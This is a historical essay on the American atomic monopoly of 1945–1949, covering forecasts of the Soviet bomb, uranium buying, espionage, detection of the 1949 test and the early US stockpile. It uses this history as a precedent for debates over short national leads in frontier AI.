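# The US nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 as a precedent for short technological leads

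## Why a four-year monopoly is used as a precedent for AI

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 16 July 1945, when it carried out the Trinity test in New Mexico, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan. Historians call these four years and six weeks the atomic monopoly. Writers on AI policy use the period as a precedent because many of them expect one country to develop some very powerful form of AI before its rivals do. They want to know what such a temporary lead is worth and what its holder should do with it.

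From 1945 to 1949, the United States alone held the most powerful weapon ever built. Within four months of the first test, its government said publicly that it could not expect to keep this monopoly, and in 1946 it offered, on conditions, to place the technology under an international body. It still ended the period in an arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, put the number of nuclear bombs at fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. One explanation is that Washington pressed its advantage too little. Another, which implies the opposite policy for AI, is that it offered too little in exchange for Soviet restraint.

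### Timeline, 1945–1961

The dates run past 1949 because Americans still feared Soviet weapons programmes after the monopoly ended, and twice in the following decade they feared a Soviet lead that did not exist.

- 16 July 1945: Scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, detonate the first atomic bomb at the Alamogordo Bombing Range, an event that the Department of Energy's *Testing the Bomb* describes.
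- 6 and 9 August 1945: American aircraft drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan announces its surrender on 15 August.
- 15 November 1945: The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declare that no single nation can in fact have a monopoly of atomic weapons. President Harry Truman recalls the declaration in his 1949 statement on the Soviet test, which the Truman Library (1949) reproduces.
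- June 1946: Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presents a plan for international control. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answers with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones.
- December 1946: Ten members vote for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstain, which amounts to a veto.
- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union secretly tests a bomb at Semipalatinsk. An American aircraft picks up radioactive debris on a flight of 3 September, and Truman announces the test on 23 September. Burr (2009) reconstructs the sequence from declassified records.
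- 14 April 1950: American officials call for massive military spending in NSC 68, an interagency report that the Soviet bomb helped to prompt.
- November 1952: The United States tests a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon.
- Mid-1950s: Some Americans come to believe that the Soviet Union has built a huge bomber force, the "bomber gap" that Gresham describes.
- 1957: The Soviet Union launches the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and then Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Fear of a "missile gap" follows.
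- 21 September 1961: American intelligence agencies conclude that the Soviet Union has only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that can reach the United States. The text is in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and the date in the Office of the Historian's *September 1961*. In 1960, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA had forecast 150 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

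### What a bomb required in 1945

Physicists in many countries already knew the theory. To turn it into a weapon, a government needed fissile material, a working design and a bomber within range of the target.

The atoms of fissile material split when struck by neutrons and release more neutrons, which split further atoms in a chain reaction. Uranium-235 is fissile but makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium (Gosling 2010, *The Manhattan Project*). Engineers had to separate it from the almost identical uranium-238 and gather enough to sustain the reaction, a quantity called the critical mass. The alternative was plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. The United States built an industrial complex for each route: Oak Ridge in Tennessee pursued three methods of enriching uranium in parallel, and Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium (National Park Service, *What is the Manhattan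 Project?*). Even so, the country had enough weapons-grade uranium for only one bomb in July 1945, according to the Department of Energy.

The uranium bomb used a gun-type design, which fires one piece of uranium into another, and its designers trusted it enough to ship it to the Pacific without a full test. Smithsonian Magazine's *Wendover's Atomic Secret* explains that plutonium would not work in a gun because impurities could set the bomb off too early. Plutonium needed a harder design, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides at once, and Trinity was the test of that design.

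The United States also needed aircraft that could deliver the bomb. The uranium bomb was almost ten feet long and weighed about five tons. The B-29 was the only American aircraft that could carry either type of atomic bomb, and it had to be rebuilt first, which took more than 6,000 man-hours for the first aircraft, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Project Silverplate* (2014). The bomber unit had 15 of these modified B-29s. Engineers had removed their armour and most of their guns so that they could carry the weight further, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing B-29 Superfortress*. The unit also needed a base close enough to Japan, which was Tinian Island, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *509th Composite Group*.

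Much of the American lead came from plants that a rival would have to build for itself. A stolen design could shorten that work, but the rival would still have to do it.

### Leads, and ways of spending them

A lead is the time a rival needs to reach the capability the leader has now, so its length depends on which capability is meant. The Soviet Union exploded a device in August 1949, but Burr notes that it had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The American lead in July 1945 was therefore a little over four years if measured to the first Soviet explosion, but a good deal longer if measured to a stock of weapons ready for use. Any claim that one country is so many months ahead in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) is ambiguous in the same way, because the figure may refer to a test score,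 a product or a system that an army can use.

The remaining lead, meaning the time left at a given date before the rival catches up, is what matters for a decision. The leader can only estimate it, because it depends on work that the rival hides. In July 1948 the director of the CIA told Truman that the most probable date for a first Soviet test was five years off, but the test came less than fourteen months later. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a similar difficulty in AI. It cites American surprise at the cheap, capable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and argues that no signal as clear as the debris from the 1949 Soviet test is likely to mark the arrival of superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work.

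A technological lead is temporary, but its holder can use it to gain something that lasts. A government might seek a military result, and some Americans in the 1940s argued for preventive war, an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. It might use the weapon to win concessions, which historians call atomic diplomacy. It might seek an agreement, as the Baruch Plan did at least on paper, or a further lead, as the United States did with the hydrogen bomb. An AI developer can also use the time to test and repair a system while no rival is close enough to take advantage of the delay.

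These uses compete to some extent, since a month of extra safety testing gives the rival a month to catch up, but they are not mutually exclusive. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that both the American and the Soviet bomb programmes went ahead unhindered during the talks of 1946, so the United States was building its arsenal while negotiating over giving it up.

### Two claims about a short AI lead

The first claim is that the leader should press a short lead while it lasts. It rests on the idea that superintelligence might give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on every rival. If that is right, a lead of a few months could make the leader's dominance permanent, and a leader who slows down risks handing the advantage to someone else. The position has had official backing in the United States. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security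 Review Commission, which reports to Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of an "eternal 1991", meaning a permanent version of the position that the United States and its allies enjoyed after the Soviet collapse. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) reports both statements and argues against them.

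The second claim is that the leader should trade a short lead for limits before the lead runs out. A promise of restraint is worth most to a rival who does not yet have the technology. Once the rival has caught up, the leader has less to offer and the rival has a programme to protect. The AI Frontiers essay also argues for limits, but for a different reason. It argues that the United States and China would both prefer mutual restraint to a race, and that each will race only if it believes the other is racing, so they should negotiate limits that each can check.

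That essay opens with the monopoly of 1945–1949. It acknowledges that the bomb gave the United States unparalleled influence, but stresses that the arms race that followed took the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. President Kennedy estimated the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would escalate to nuclear war at between one in three and even. Someone who favours racing can accept all of this and reply that rivals could match the advantage the bomb gave, but might not be able to match the advantage from superintelligence.

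Both sides assume that the lead will run out if its holder does nothing, but they disagree about what could outlast it. One side argues that the holder could make its advantage permanent, which requires the advantage to be large enough to do this before the rival catches up. The other argues that the holder could secure a lasting bargain, which requires the rival to accept it while behind and both parties to keep to it after the rival has caught up.

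### How common the comparison is

The Modern War Institute writes that experts and officials "regularly draw analogies" between the birth of nuclear weapons and superintelligence, and it includes the brief American monopoly among the episodes it lists. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a systematic review, found 43 works that draw explicitly on nuclear history or institutions to advise on AI. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and policy reports in English, and sorted the works by problem: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

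The count of 43 works does not show how often writers on AI choose this comparison over one with aviation or the internet. Hatz also left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, which may have excluded some critics of the analogy. Relatively few of the 43 are about the 1940s. Hatz observes that the earlier studies tended to focus on those years, while more recent ones focus on later arrangements such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the arms control treaties.

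Hatz's main finding is that the analogy supplies concepts and warnings, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. One proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts the Cold War concept of mutual assured destruction. Under it, each power holds back from seeking sole control of superintelligence because the others could sabotage the attempt. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, draws a warning from how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He concludes that an AI developer should not put off safety work until just before the decisive system, because leaks would keep rivals close behind and leave little time. Some scholars have also revived for AI a bold proposal from a 1946 official American report, which called for an international authority to take over all dangerous atomic work.

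Hatz argues that none of these uses requires AI to resemble the bomb closely, so critics who list the differences (AI is software, has many civilian uses and comes mostly from private firms) miss part of the point. That seems right for borrowed concepts and for proposals that widen debate, but it is a weaker defence of the two claims about short leads. Anyone who says "the Americans waited and lost their chance" or "the Americans asked for too much and got nothing" is using the 1940s as evidence about what happens to a leader, so the resemblance matters.

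Scholars draw conflicting lessons from this history. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They contrast it with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in their view became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. On that reading, a country with a technological lead may not find a partner for an agreement until it has lost that lead.

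### What a single case can show

The atomic monopoly happened only once, so it reveals little about how often a leader's offer of international control succeeds. Suppose someone starts with no idea of the success rate and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After one failure, the average estimate falls from one half to one third, and the range that holds 95% of the probability still runs from about 1% to 84%. Even this assumes that an offer to control AI would have the same underlying chance of success as the atomic offer. Nor can anyone observe what would have happened if Roosevelt had lived to 1949 or Baruch had not taken part in the negotiations.

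Zaidi and Dafoe advise readers to focus less on the episode's outcome, which a single large shock could have changed, and more on the many moments at which people received information, formed beliefs and chose a strategy. One case can contain hundreds of these moments, and memoranda and minutes often record the reasons behind them.

In Burr's account of the Soviet test, for example, Stalin's government kept the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work. It did not know that American aircraft were sampling the air for debris. Washington found out within weeks, and less than seven months after Truman's announcement his officials were recommending the build-up that Moscow had hoped to avoid. Each step has a documented motive, so one can ask whether the same motives and gaps in knowledge are present with AI. The documents do not show how probable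 the whole chain would be in another setting.

Historians have written far more about the American side than the Soviet one, which is why Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on the United States. Explanations of Soviet aims in 1946 therefore rest on less evidence than explanations of American aims.

The United States misjudged Soviet progress both during its monopoly and after it. American analysts expected the first Soviet bomb to take years longer than it did, and a decade later the CIA expected far more Soviet missiles than there were. The same government made both errors about the same secretive opponent, so they are hardly independent cases, but they show that a government can misjudge its remaining lead in either direction.

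## How long the monopoly was expected to last, and why it ended in 1949

American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb ranged from two years to never. The historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that this was a fairly easy forecasting problem, because the Americans were watching one adversary and one technology, and had already built a bomb themselves. Almost all of them still expected the monopoly to last longer than it did.

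The earliest well-known estimate came before the bomb existed. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, and James Conant, who chaired its National Defense Research Committee, wrote to Secretary of War Henry Stimson about postwar control of atomic energy. They thought the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to a Department of Energy history published by OSTI, the department's technical information office. They also warned him that secrecy would not work for long as an international policy, according to the history blog Restricted Data (2012). In *Memorandum discussed with the President*, Stimson (1945) told Truman on 25 April 1945 that no other nation could match the American position for some years, but that the United States was practically certain to lose it eventually.

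That June a committee of Manhattan Project scientists led by the physicist James Franck sent Stimson what became known as the Franck Report (1945). The committee expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

From 1946 the official forecasts came from intelligence analysts, chiefly in the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) of the new CIA and its immediate forerunner. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) follows their work up to the week of the Soviet test. Two documents are especially useful: the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which went to Truman, and a State Department note that accompanied the July 1949 estimate.

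Measured against the actual date of the test, 29 August 1949, the main forecasts did as follows:

| Forecaster | Date | First Soviet bomb expected | Reasoning | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | In three or four years (1947–1948) | A free country could not keep the secret for long | One to two years too early | OSTI; Gosling |
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | Three or four years after the first American demonstration (1948–1949) | Soviet physicists knew the basic facts by 1940, and a country that size would have ore | At most about a year too early | Franck Report |
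| General Leslie Groves | September 1945 | In seven to ten years at a peacetime pace (1952–1955) | Three years for the science and five for the industry, even with a major effort | Three to six years too late | Gordin |
| Groves | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years if done in complete secrecy (1960–1965) | A war-ravaged economy and poor engineers | 11 to 16 years too late | Gordin |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | In five years (about 1951) | Incentives, talent, technology, starting point and access to uranium | About two years too late | Gordin |
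| ORE | October 1946 | 1950–1953 | Soviet industry, German scientists and American experience | Four months to four years too late | Steury |
| CIA | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953; mid-1950 "remotely possible" | American, British and Canadian experience projected forward | Nearly four years too late | CIA |
| Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee | July 1949 | Most probably mid-1953; mid-1950 at the earliest | Limited uranium, plus the first direct evidence of Soviet plants | Nearly four years too late | Burr; State Department |
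| CIA | 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 | Repeated the July estimate | The test had taken place three weeks before | Burr |

The guesses varied so widely that at least one was likely to be close, so a single accurate forecast is weak evidence of good judgement. Scientists as a group did not forecast well either. Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that the Soviets needed at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if they still had no bomb in 1970. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote the same year that they would not have one "for a long time to come", which he later called a bad guess. Surprisingly, Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates, and so were further from the actual date.

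Many forecasters also did not say whether "five years" meant the time to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stock of bombs. Gordin notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. Franck's committee was more careful, allowing three or four years for rivals to overcome the head start and eight or ten for them to draw even, provided that the United States kept working hard. The second estimate proved too short, given how late the Soviets began producing bombs in quantity.

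ORE's estimates became less accurate over time. In October 1946 the analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953 and warned that any such projection was "at best educated guesswork". In December 1947 they doubted that the Soviets could produce a bomb before 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and they were still circulating it on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. ORE gave the subject little attention. Steury counts about 80 ORE estimates from 1946 to 1949, and none deals with atomic energy alone.

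These forecasts were meant to be cautious. Gordon Arneson, who wrote the State Department note of July 1949, explained that military planners used the estimates and wanted to be safe, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably fast. Even with that assumption, the date the analysts considered most probable was almost four years too late.

After the test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the error had been only "a few months". That was true only when counting from mid-1950, the date his analysts had called the earliest possible. The CIA's revised *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), dated 25 October, made the same comparison. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, read the mid-1953 date aloud from the agency's own estimate, and one of his colleagues called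 it a "very bad mis-estimate".

### Why officials expected a longer lead

In public, Americans talked about the "secret" of the atomic bomb as though it were a single piece of knowledge that a government could lock away. Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican senator, wrote in 1946 that "our 'secret'" would probably last no more than five years. Physicists tended to think the secret was the physics, which they did not consider very hard. Many of them had met the leading Soviet physicists before the war and thought them as capable as the people at Los Alamos.

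The most valuable fact about the bomb was that it would work, and the United States revealed this at Hiroshima. Franck's committee had anticipated the problem. It wrote that if the race was inevitable, the country might gain more by holding back the weapon and leaving other nations to guess whether it worked. Sixty years later, Steury called the certainty that a bomb could be built an "incalculable" advantage for the Soviet programme.

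Truman's position was inconsistent. When he announced the Soviet test in *Statement by the President* (1949), he recalled having said almost four years earlier that the essential theory was already widely known and that foreign research could catch up in time. Yet according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, he had also thought that the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, and he was baffled to hear that "those Asiatics" had managed it.

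Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the hard part of building a bomb was industrial rather than a secret formula, and he had reason to, having organised the construction of the plants. He grew more confident of his estimate as industrialists testified on the question in 1945, according to War on the Rocks. In June 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets would have needed at least a decade even if Washington had sent them the project's complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. He wrote that one plant at Oak Ridge had taken 12,000 construction drawings and that the plans for the whole site weighed more than 230 tons. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) quotes his further claim that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and technical skill to come close.

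Groves was right about most of the obstacles. Gordin argues that the poor state of heavy industry, the shortage of uranium and the needs of civilians slowed the Soviet programme most. But Groves missed how far Stalin would go to overcome them. Stalin could starve the civilian economy without facing unrest and strip factories from central and eastern Europe. State terror could speed up construction and mining but not physics, so the time needed for the physics turned out to be a fair guide to the time needed for the whole programme. On this account the physicists were partly lucky, because they had paid less attention to the industrial obstacles and Stalin then reduced the delay those obstacles caused.

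Bush warned Stimson in 1944 that an attempt by Washington and London to keep the bomb to themselves might provoke the Soviets into extraordinary efforts. Groves's estimate of seven to ten years assumed that the Soviets would make a normal peacetime effort, which Bush doubted.

### The attempt to corner uranium

Groves had another reason for confidence, which few people outside the government knew. The Combined Development Trust, an Anglo-American body that he chaired, was buying up the world's uranium ore, most of it from the Belgian Congo, to supply the American programme and keep rich ore out of Soviet hands. On 3 December 1945, Groves reported that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of the uranium output of the countries then producing it (Groves 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*).

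Groves's figure covered only current output, though Gordin describes it as 97% of the world's known uranium. In the same letter, Groves listed large but poorer deposits in Sweden that the group did not control. Hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war because it had few industrial uses apart from a yellow pigment. Once governments searched for it, they found it was reasonably plentiful. In June 1945, Franck's committee had argued that American security could not rest on the Soviet Union having no ore, since a country covering a fifth of the earth's land was too likely to have some. The committee also noted that the old mines in Czechoslovakia were outside Western control.

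The buying campaign hampered the Soviet programme. The United States had a near-monopoly on ore containing at least 50% uranium, while the Soviets often had to work with ore containing 1 or 2%. But it also misled the analysts, who came to think the shortage cancelled out anything the Soviets might gain from spies or captured German scientists. British intelligence also reasoned from the ore supply, but arrived at an earlier date, January 1951.

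Evidence against this view reached the CIA from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant there had begun making very pure calcium, a metal that can be used to separate uranium from its ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month. The United States was then making 3 to 5 tons a year, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much calcium that pure. Shipping papers later showed that three railway wagons of it left in July 1947 for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a team of German specialists was producing uranium metal. Analysts calculated from the amount of calcium that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

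In a report of 1 June 1947, the analysts recognized that the calcium pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium. They rejected that conclusion because prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had too little ore for a project of that size. They concluded instead that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. If Soviet work continued from there at the American pace, the first bomb could come no earlier than January 1950.

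American experience was a very good guide to how long the Soviet Union would take to get from its first reactor to its first test. The United States took thirty-one and a half months to get from its first reactor to Trinity, and the Soviet Union, which started its first reactor in December 1946, took thirty-two. Steury concludes that American experience did not provide a valid timeline for the Soviet programme. The closeness of the match is partly chance, but it suggests that the comparison was sound and that the analysts applied it from the wrong date. They also treated the American pace as the worst case, when the Soviet Union roughly matched it.

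Those estimating when the Soviet Union would get the bomb had few means of checking. The CIA had no agents inside the country, and by March 1948 its field staff were complaining that no useful scientific information was coming out. The armed services leaned towards the estimates that suited them. The Air Force, which would carry the bombs, favoured a short one, and the Navy favoured a long one.

### How the Soviet Union built its bomb

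Soviet physicists had begun work on a bomb in the middle of the war, and the programme became a higher priority after Hiroshima. A decree of August 1945 put it under a special committee led by Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, and the interior ministry ran the weapons plants directly. But the CIA told Truman in 1948 that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

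Uranium was the worst shortage, and most of the supply came from territory the Red Army had occupied. Arneson's note of July 1949 put total Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, of which 470 to 700 tons came from abroad. Saxony, in eastern Germany, supplied 250 to 400 tons and Czechoslovakia 200 to 250. By 1946 the Soviets were also mining poorer ore in the Urals, although Western analysts had no direct evidence of it. German specialists helped turn the ore into metal at Elektrostal and worked on separating isotopes at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea.

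The Americans had already published part of what the Soviet programme needed to know. The Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, came out in 1945 and described in general terms how the United States had made its fissile material. It left out the design of the bomb, but a rival could learn from it which production methods were worth the money.

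Spies supplied much of the rest. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team and who passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers followed that design for their own first bomb. Lobner, in an account of the test, gives the bomb's yield as about 22 kilotons and says more cautiously that it "may have been very similar" to the Nagasaki bomb. As soon as it went off, Beria telephoned an observer who had also watched American tests in 1946 and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?", according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*.

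None of the American forecasters explicitly allowed for any of this. Groves knew more than the others about Soviet spying but seems not to have considered it, while ORE believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from it. When a senator asked at the congressional hearing in October 1949 how the Soviets could have "stumbled" on the best method without help, Hillenkoetter credited the quality of Soviet science. The British arrested Fuchs a few months later.

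Burr cites the historian David Holloway's estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Gordin agrees that the spies obtained significant details, but he gives more weight to Stalin's ability to force the pace of construction and mining. If Holloway is right, a programme without spies would have tested its first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. The British estimate of January 1951 and Bethe and Seitz's estimate of five years would then have been about right, but the CIA's estimate of mid-1953 would still have been two to three years late. On that reckoning, spying explains between a quarter and a half of the CIA's error, and most of the rest is probably due to the ore and Stalin's forced pace.

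Even with a stolen design, the Soviets had to make their own plutonium. In October 1949 the CIA concluded that they must have had at least one production reactor running since about October 1948 to make enough for the test. The test surprised Americans, but researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, later wrote in a report quoted by TIME that, given how early the Soviets had begun, "we should perhaps have been surprised that it took them so long".

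### How the United States found out

Hardly anyone in American intelligence expected a test in 1949, but other officials had prepared for one. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, gave the air force the job of detecting foreign atomic explosions. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had been pressing for such a system to avoid what he called an "atomic Pearl Harbor". An interim network was running routinely by the spring of 1949. Weather aircraft carried filters over the North Pacific to catch radioactive dust, and technicians checked the filters with Geiger counters after each flight. The system had raised 111 alerts before September, all caused by natural events such as earthquakes.

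Alert 112 came from the flight of 3 September, between Japan and Alaska. The first reaction was cautious. On 9 September, Hillenkoetter told Truman in the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) that the air held more radioactivity than anyone had measured since the American tests at Eniwetok the year before. The possible causes he listed were an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases that had drifted from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet bomb plant.

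The air force flew more missions to collect samples and told the British, who sent up aircraft as the contaminated air passed north of Scotland. The US Navy, which had been collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington since April, also found debris in it. Chemists at Los Alamos and at Tracerlab, a private contractor, analysed the debris separately, and Los Alamos judged that most of the radioactivity came from fission that had probably happened within the past month. From this evidence, air force scientists concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August.

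On 20 September a group of experts led by Bush endorsed that conclusion. Oppenheimer, who had expected no Soviet bomb for a long time, agreed. On the same day the CIA issued the paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Its analysts had so little contact with the scientific side of intelligence that they were forecasting an event the air force had already detected.

Truman withheld the news for some days. According to notes by George Elsey, a White House aide, the military wanted to release it at once. The president wanted to be sure of the evidence first, and the British had also warned him that they were about to devalue the pound, which they did on 18 September. He thought two shocks together would be too much. He told the Cabinet on the morning of Friday 23 September, and the White House announced the news at eleven o'clock.

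The Soviet government replied without admitting that it had tested a weapon, and tried to suggest that it had had the bomb since 1947. Its spies in the British Embassy later told it how the Americans had detected the test.

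## What the monopoly bought: the arsenal, the war plans and diplomacy

For most of the monopoly the United States had very few atomic bombs, and for part of it had none ready to drop. Hardly anyone knew this. Senator McMahon, who had written the law that put the bomb programme under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He complained that only the members of the Atomic Energy Commission, senior officers and a few others could say, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

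The answer that year was 170. The official counts below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The last column shows the larger figures from *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT.

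| Year | Weapons (official count) | Combined yield in kilotons | NRDC's estimate of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 | 369 |

Each of NRDC's figures is the average of two consecutive official counts, rounded to a whole number. The 32 for 1947, for example, is the average of 13 and 50, which is 31.5, rounded up. NRDC's table gives year-end totals, while the official counts seem to be for the middle of the year, so NRDC probably estimated its totals from the counts on either side. The official counts should replace these estimates. An older guess was much less accurate. Norris, Cochran and Arkin, in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, written before the government released the full series, put the total at 700 by 1950.

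In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked General Groves for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The stockpile did not reach 123 until sometime between mid-1948 and mid-1949, the last year of the monopoly.

### Why there were so few bombs

The army handed the bomb programme to the Atomic Energy Commission on 1 January 1947. A month later Robert Bacher, the only commissioner who knew the technology well, came back from Los Alamos and told the Commission's scientific advisers how many weapons it had inherited. They closed their notebooks while he recited the numbers. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, reports that until a few weeks earlier only Groves and a very few of his staff had known them.

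In early April, the Commission presented Truman with a memorandum that had the numbers left blank, and its chairman, David Lilienthal, filled them in aloud. The United States probably had the parts for seven bombs, but it had no assembled bomb. Hewlett and Duncan call the news "shocking" and write that the memorandum was too sensitive even for the White House files. Seven is fewer than the official count of nine for the previous summer, most likely because the official count includes weapons that lacked some essential part.

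Norris and colleagues explain that two components of the plutonium bomb were especially scarce. The first was the high-explosive castings, the shaped blocks that squeeze the core; acceptable new ones became available only in April 1947. The second was the initiator, a small device at the centre of the core that releases neutrons at the right moment to start the chain reaction. It contained polonium, which loses half its radioactivity in 138 days, so the laboratories had to keep making initiators just to keep the existing bombs usable. The Commission added a shift at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, to produce more components.

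The places that did this work had deteriorated since the war. Most of the well-known scientists had left Los Alamos in 1945. Weapon parts went to Sandia for testing and assembly, a base outside Albuquerque with a dozen ramshackle wooden buildings and four newer ones, most of them also wooden. Oppenheimer visited both places with other advisers that April and told Bacher by telephone that some of them could now "see the bottom of the barrel".

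Uranium was also scarce, despite Groves's buying campaign. The Congo mine that supplied most of the ore had nearly exhausted its upper levels and might have to close for a year while its owners sank a new shaft. Britain was also taking half of the ore under an agreement of July 1946, although it had no immediate use for it. In December 1947 the British gave up this share and a wartime promise that neither country would use the bomb without the other's consent. In return they got a promise of technical help with peaceful uses of atomic energy, according to the encyclopedia American Foreign Relations, which adds that American nuclear diplomacy in this period was aimed more directly at Britain than at the Soviet Union.

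Even with a complete set of parts, 39 trained men needed more than two days to assemble a Mark III, the standard bomb and a version of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The armed forces were training assembly teams, but the bombs belonged to the Commission, and the teams had to return them after every exercise. In August 1947 the Commission opposed handing the weapons over because the military lacked the technical skill to look after them. But the military could not acquire that skill without custody of the weapons, as the Office of the Secretary of Defense notes in an official history.

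The number of aircraft was another limit, since each modified B-29 could carry only one atomic bomb. By mid-1948 the air force had about 30 of these B-29s, all in one unit in New Mexico.

### What the Sandstone tests changed

The scientists were also unsure how well the bombs in storage would work. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, noted early in 1947 that the uranium bomb had exploded only once, over Hiroshima. The plutonium bomb had gone off several times, but only the Trinity test had produced reliable measurements. Small changes had occurred when production restarted, and Bradbury feared that together they might make the bombs less reliable. He wanted a new series of tests to check the existing models and try more efficient ones.

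The result was Operation Sandstone, three explosions at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific in April and May 1948. The scientists tested two improvements, the levitated core and the composite core. In a levitated core, a gap separates the fissile core from the heavy shell around it, so the shell is already moving fast when it hits. Norris and colleagues put the gain at 75% more yield from the same quantity of fissile material. A composite core combines plutonium with uranium-235, which was useful because the country had more enriched uranium than plutonium, and the old uranium bomb used its uranium very wastefully.

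A better supply of castings and initiators probably explains the rise from 13 bombs to 50. The Sandstone tests do not, since the count of 50 dates from only weeks after the last test. The tests did make possible the new cores used in the Mark IV, the first atomic bomb the United States mass-produced, which went into production in March 1949. The average yield per weapon rose from 20 kilotons in 1947 to about 32 in 1950. Officials now had reason to think they could make many more bombs from the same ore, and in 1949 they argued over how far to expand production.

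### Halfmoon, Trojan and the authority to use the bomb

American planners assumed that a war would begin with a Soviet offensive they could not stop. They thought the Soviet Union could mobilize up to 245 divisions, while the United States had one division left in Europe by mid-1947. In the early plans, American and British troops would fall back as far as the Pyrenees. The bomb was the only means of hitting back quickly, and the plans called for bombers to attack the Soviet Union from bases in Britain, the Middle East or Karachi, and Okinawa.

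Under Halfmoon, the plan of May 1948, the air force would drop 50 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities. The official count of the US stockpile for that summer is also 50, so the attack would have used every bomb. Crews would have had to assemble the bombs first, and most of the available aircraft would have had to fly more than once.

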